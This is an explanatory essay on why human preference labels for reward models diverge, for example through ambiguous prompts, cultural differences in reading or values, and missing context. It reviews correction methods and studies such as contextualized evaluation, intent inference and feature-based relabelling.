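Raters 1 and 2 gave the reply different scores, but both placed it halfway between the examples. Raters 2 and 3 gave it the same score, although rater 3 thought it was closer to the courteous example.

The method requires two extra ratings per criterion. It assumes that all raters see the examples the same way, so an ambiguous example would spoil the correction. It also treats the scale as evenly spaced, which seems reasonable, since *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) found that most survey respondents use scales linearly or almost linearly.

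A simpler correction rescales each person's ratings by their own average and spread. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), Japanese participants gave higher ratings on average than Argentine or Italian ones but chose the ends of the scale about half as often. Rescaling removed most of the raw difference between countries. Like corrections based on group averages, rescaling can also erase real differences, which anchoring vignettes can preserve.

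### After collection

Once the labels are in, a researcher can look for differential item functioning, which occurs when people from two groups who agree on other items respond differently to a particular one. Suppose raters in two countries have judged 20 clear pairs of replies, choosing each time between a frank reply and a discreet one. The researcher groups raters by how often they chose the frank reply, then compares the countries within each group. These invented figures are the percentages choosing the frank reply on another clear item, and Response A on the sister item:

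| Frank choices out of 20 | Clear item: Country 1 | Clear item: Country 2 | Sister item: Country 1 | Sister item: Country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 30 | 30 | 55 | 35 |
| 7–13 | 50 | 51 | 65 | 44 |
| 14–20 | 71 | 70 | 76 | 55 |

If Country 1 has more people who value frankness, its overall figure for the clear item will be higher, but the difference disappears when the researcher compares people who value frankness equally. On the sister item, a gap of about 20 points remains in every row, so something about that item leads people who otherwise agree to answer differently.

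The table doesn't show the cause. The raters may read the pronoun differently, or they may have different views about bosses that the other 20 items didn't measure. The method also fails if the same misunderstanding affects every item, for instance if everyone in one country takes "better" to mean "more polite". It needs no new labels if enough raters have judged the same items, but in datasets like PRISM they rarely have.

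### A complete test for the sister and her boss

An experiment can separate the two explanations. Raters in two countries would each see one of three versions of the prompt, chosen at random:

- **Ambiguous:** "My sister told her boss that she had made a mistake."
- **Sister at fault:** "My sister told her boss that she, my sister, had made a mistake."
- **Boss at fault:** "My sister told her boss that the boss had made a mistake."

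Each version ends with "Was she right to say it?" and comes with the same two replies, in random order. Each rater sees only one version, because comparing versions would reveal the ambiguity. Raters choose a reply, answer the reading check and explain their choice in a sentence. With 400 raters per version in each country, or 2,400 in all, the margin of error for a difference between countries is at most about seven percentage points.

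The table gives three possible outcomes, using invented figures. Each cell has the figure for Country 1 followed by the figure for Country 2.

| Difference between countries | Chose A, sister at fault (%) | Chose A, boss at fault (%) | Chose A, ambiguous (%) | Thought the sister erred, ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings only | 90, 90 | 20, 20 | 76, 41 | 80, 30 |
| Values only | 90, 90 | 20, 50 | 62, 74 | 60, 60 |
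| Both | 90, 90 | 20, 50 | 76, 62 | 80, 30 |

If the countries differ only in how they read the prompt, their raters disagree on the ambiguous version and the reading check, but agree once the prompt specifies who was at fault. If they differ only in values, the reading check gives the same result in both countries, but their ratings still differ on at least one clarified version. In this case, many people in Country 2 dislike advice on correcting a superior, which shows only when the boss is at fault. A researcher who tested only the "sister at fault" version would conclude that the two countries had the same values.

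In the last row, the countries differ substantially in both readings and values, but these differences partly cancel out, so the ambiguous version produces a gap of only 14 points.

The design also contains a check on itself. If the reading explains the labels, the share choosing A in the ambiguous version should be

(share who thought the sister erred × A's share when she did) + (share who thought the boss erred × A's share when the boss did)

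For Country 2 in the first row, this gives 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 20 = 41 per cent. If the actual figure were 60, either the reading check would be an inaccurate measure of what raters had pictured, or the clarified versions would have changed more than the pronoun. Nearly everyone should pass the reading check on the clarified versions.

If ratings still differ between the two countries, the cause may be wording rather than values, because raters in one country may take "right" to mean moral while raters in the other take it to mean wise. Their written reasons may show which meaning they used. One prompt can't represent a whole dataset, so a developer would want to repeat the test on a range of items.

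### Adding context

The simplest repair is to supply the missing information. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding hypothetical follow-up questions and answers to a user's query. For example, the rater might see "Is coffee good for you?" followed by "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes." Three AI models agreed that 1,881 of 3,580 queries from public test sets needed such context, then wrote it. People who checked a sample judged about 76 per cent of the follow-up questions important and about 90 per cent of the answer sets realistic.

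Human raters then compared replies from three pairs of AI models. When raters saw the context, the average share siding with the majority rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the pair and on whether the models had also seen it. Only the largest increase was statistically significant. Agreement reached 74 to 76 per cent, which is still weak. Three people choosing between two replies at random would average 75 per cent if they never declared a tie. But context made raters less likely to justify their choices by style or length.

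Malaviya and colleagues also report that context can reverse which model wins. Without context, human raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49 to 40 per cent. When both the models and the raters had it, GPT-4o won by 53 to 33. When only the raters had it, Gemini still won, by 51 to 41. For human raters, the reversal therefore depended on the models writing different replies. AI judges, however, changed their verdict even when only they had the context.

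Reward models benefit from context too. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, divide a reward model's error into two parts:

error in the score gap ≤ error given the true context + error from guessing the wrong context

In the sister example, the score gap is +2.20 if the sister erred and −1.39 if the boss did. A reward model could predict the gap perfectly in each context and still be wrong by 3.59 points if it misidentified who erred.

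One dataset is designed so that the context always determines which reply is better. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and the better reply depends on whether the user wants arguments from nutrition and history or from economics. Without context, a 7-billion-parameter reward model did no better than chance. Adding a one-sentence criterion raised its accuracy to 87 per cent, and training on similar examples raised it to 98.5 per cent.

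The gain was much smaller on real human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare AI models. The trained model scored 77.2 per cent without context and 78.1 per cent with context that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and replies. When GPT-4 also saw which reply the person chose, the score was 90.9 per cent. That context partly reveals the answer, but the difference suggests that the hard part is finding out what the user meant.

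Reward models also make poor use of the context they have. When Pitis and colleagues instructed models to rate bad replies higher, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model still favoured the normally preferred Chatbot Arena reply 65 per cent of the time. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), information about users' values and preferred style improved reward models' accuracy to at most 75 per cent, although the examples were chosen so that the right context would settle every one. Instructing a model to use the context may not help. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), adding an instruction to study the user's earlier choices raised a small model's accuracy by 0.6 points on one dataset and lowered it by 1.7 on another.

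### Inferring intent and rewriting prompts

Instead of asking the user, a system can infer the intent. Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, train a module to do this and add a bonus for replies that match its guess:

new reward = ordinary reward + λ × similarity between the reply and the inferred intent

where λ sets the size of the bonus. On their own test of cultural preferences, this raised a small model's win rate from 58.6 per cent with direct preference optimisation to 68.1. When they replaced the guesses with one average intent for every prompt, the rate fell back to 58.4. The models were GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B, both tiny by current standards, and the method trains the language model directly, so the experiment doesn't show that a separate reward model would improve.

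Wang and colleagues warn that wrong guesses could reinforce stereotypes. One of their own examples is a question about which drink probably caused Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease, and they fault the ordinary method for missing the cultural context. But his name is the prompt's only clue to his culture, and a man called Ali Khalid may well drink alcohol.

Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, rewrite weak prompts before generating the replies to be compared. Their system picks out prompts whose replies score badly, has GPT-4o diagnose problems such as ambiguity, and revises the prompts. After adjusting for length, one language model trained on the resulting data won 18.8 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 11.9 per cent with the original prompts and 9.0 per cent with a filtered version of the original data. Rewriting added about $0.0026 per sample. But human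 checkers found that only 88.4 per cent of the rewritten prompts kept the core of the original task. An existing reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment didn't test a new one.

### Recording reasons and relabelling

Written reasons can reveal differences between raters who chose the same label. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) used such reasons to turn four-category ratings into scores from 0 to 100, so two people who chose the same category for different reasons could receive different scores. This did not worsen agreement between raters. However, asking for reasons takes time and may affect the judgement. According to *Thinking-aloud methodology applied to health questionnaire development and validation*, the psychologists who developed the thinking-aloud method wanted people to report their thoughts without explaining them, because explaining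 could disturb the thinking.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for patterns in labels that developers already have. They train a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes the difference between two replies using a few features from a list of 32. An AI model describes each feature in words, such as "refuses user's request", and a regression estimates how the feature affects a reply's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length. In Community Alignment, at least one feature active in the pair matched the rater's written explanation in 60 per cent of the cases they checked, compared with 33 per cent for random inactive features.

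In the Chatbot Arena data, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the preferred reply was often unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the strongest examples of this pattern and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent (guessing would score 25), and its performance elsewhere showed no clear loss.

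That is a large improvement, but it came from replacing the visitors' preference with a safety standard, not from correcting a misreading. The visitors probably understood the replies and preferred the ones that complied. A developer may have good reason to make this change, but the new labels no longer represent what the visitors wanted.

Another of their findings is easy to misread. In Community Alignment, replies that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The examples suggest that raters disliked the topic because it had nothing to do with the prompt. Indifference to the environment seems less likely, since 75 per cent of the raters placed themselves on the left or in the centre politically. A reward model could wrongly learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

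Of these repairs, explicit context and relabelling by feature have improved reward models in tests. *ResponseRank* (2025) raised a reward model's score on a general test by 3 points by using agreement between raters as a sign of how strong a preference is. Using raters' own statements about strength raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Distributional reward models have also helped, mainly with detecting disputes. In simulated tasks, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) sped up reward learning by aiming preference questions at features left unspecified. None of these studies tested whether a reward model improves when human raters judge a clarified version of the same prompt.

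### Steering raters and losing minorities

A clarification can push raters towards the answer its author expects. Guirado (2020), in *The Ambiguity Problem in Experimental Semantics*, suspects that "really" and "actually" in the Gödel story make the descriptivist answer sound like the one the experimenters endorse. Guirado also thinks East Asian participants may be reluctant to credit a thief, and proposes a story without one, in which an editor prints the wrong name by accident. Guirado bases these suggestions on general research about culture and surveys, and didn't test them. Guirado concedes that the new story is flawed too, because "Gödel" now seems to be a name for whoever proved the theorem.

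One safeguard is to write two clarifications of the same reading. "My sister told her boss that the boss had made a mistake" and "My sister pointed out her boss's mistake" both identify "she" as the boss, but the second also implies that the sister was right. If raters label the two versions differently, the wording has changed more than who "she" refers to.

Removing unusual raters works if they were careless, but on an ambiguous item it can remove a reading. For *CIG* (2026), a study of how much new information people contribute to discussions, researchers hired two annotators per session, added a third if the two agreed poorly, and removed the outlier, dropping 10 of 88 people. Suppose 30 per cent of raters think the boss made the mistake, and a developer takes three raters at a time and drops anyone outvoted by the other two. Seventy per cent of those dropped will hold that view, and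 its share among the remaining raters will fall from 30 to about 19 per cent.

Removing raters who contradict *themselves* is safer, but not neutral. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and ideological traits explained little of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, so this filter might not exclude any recognisable group, but it would still have removed raters who tended to see less harm. A developer could instead remove only raters who fail questions with a definite answer, such as who made the mistake in a clarified prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters improves a reward model.
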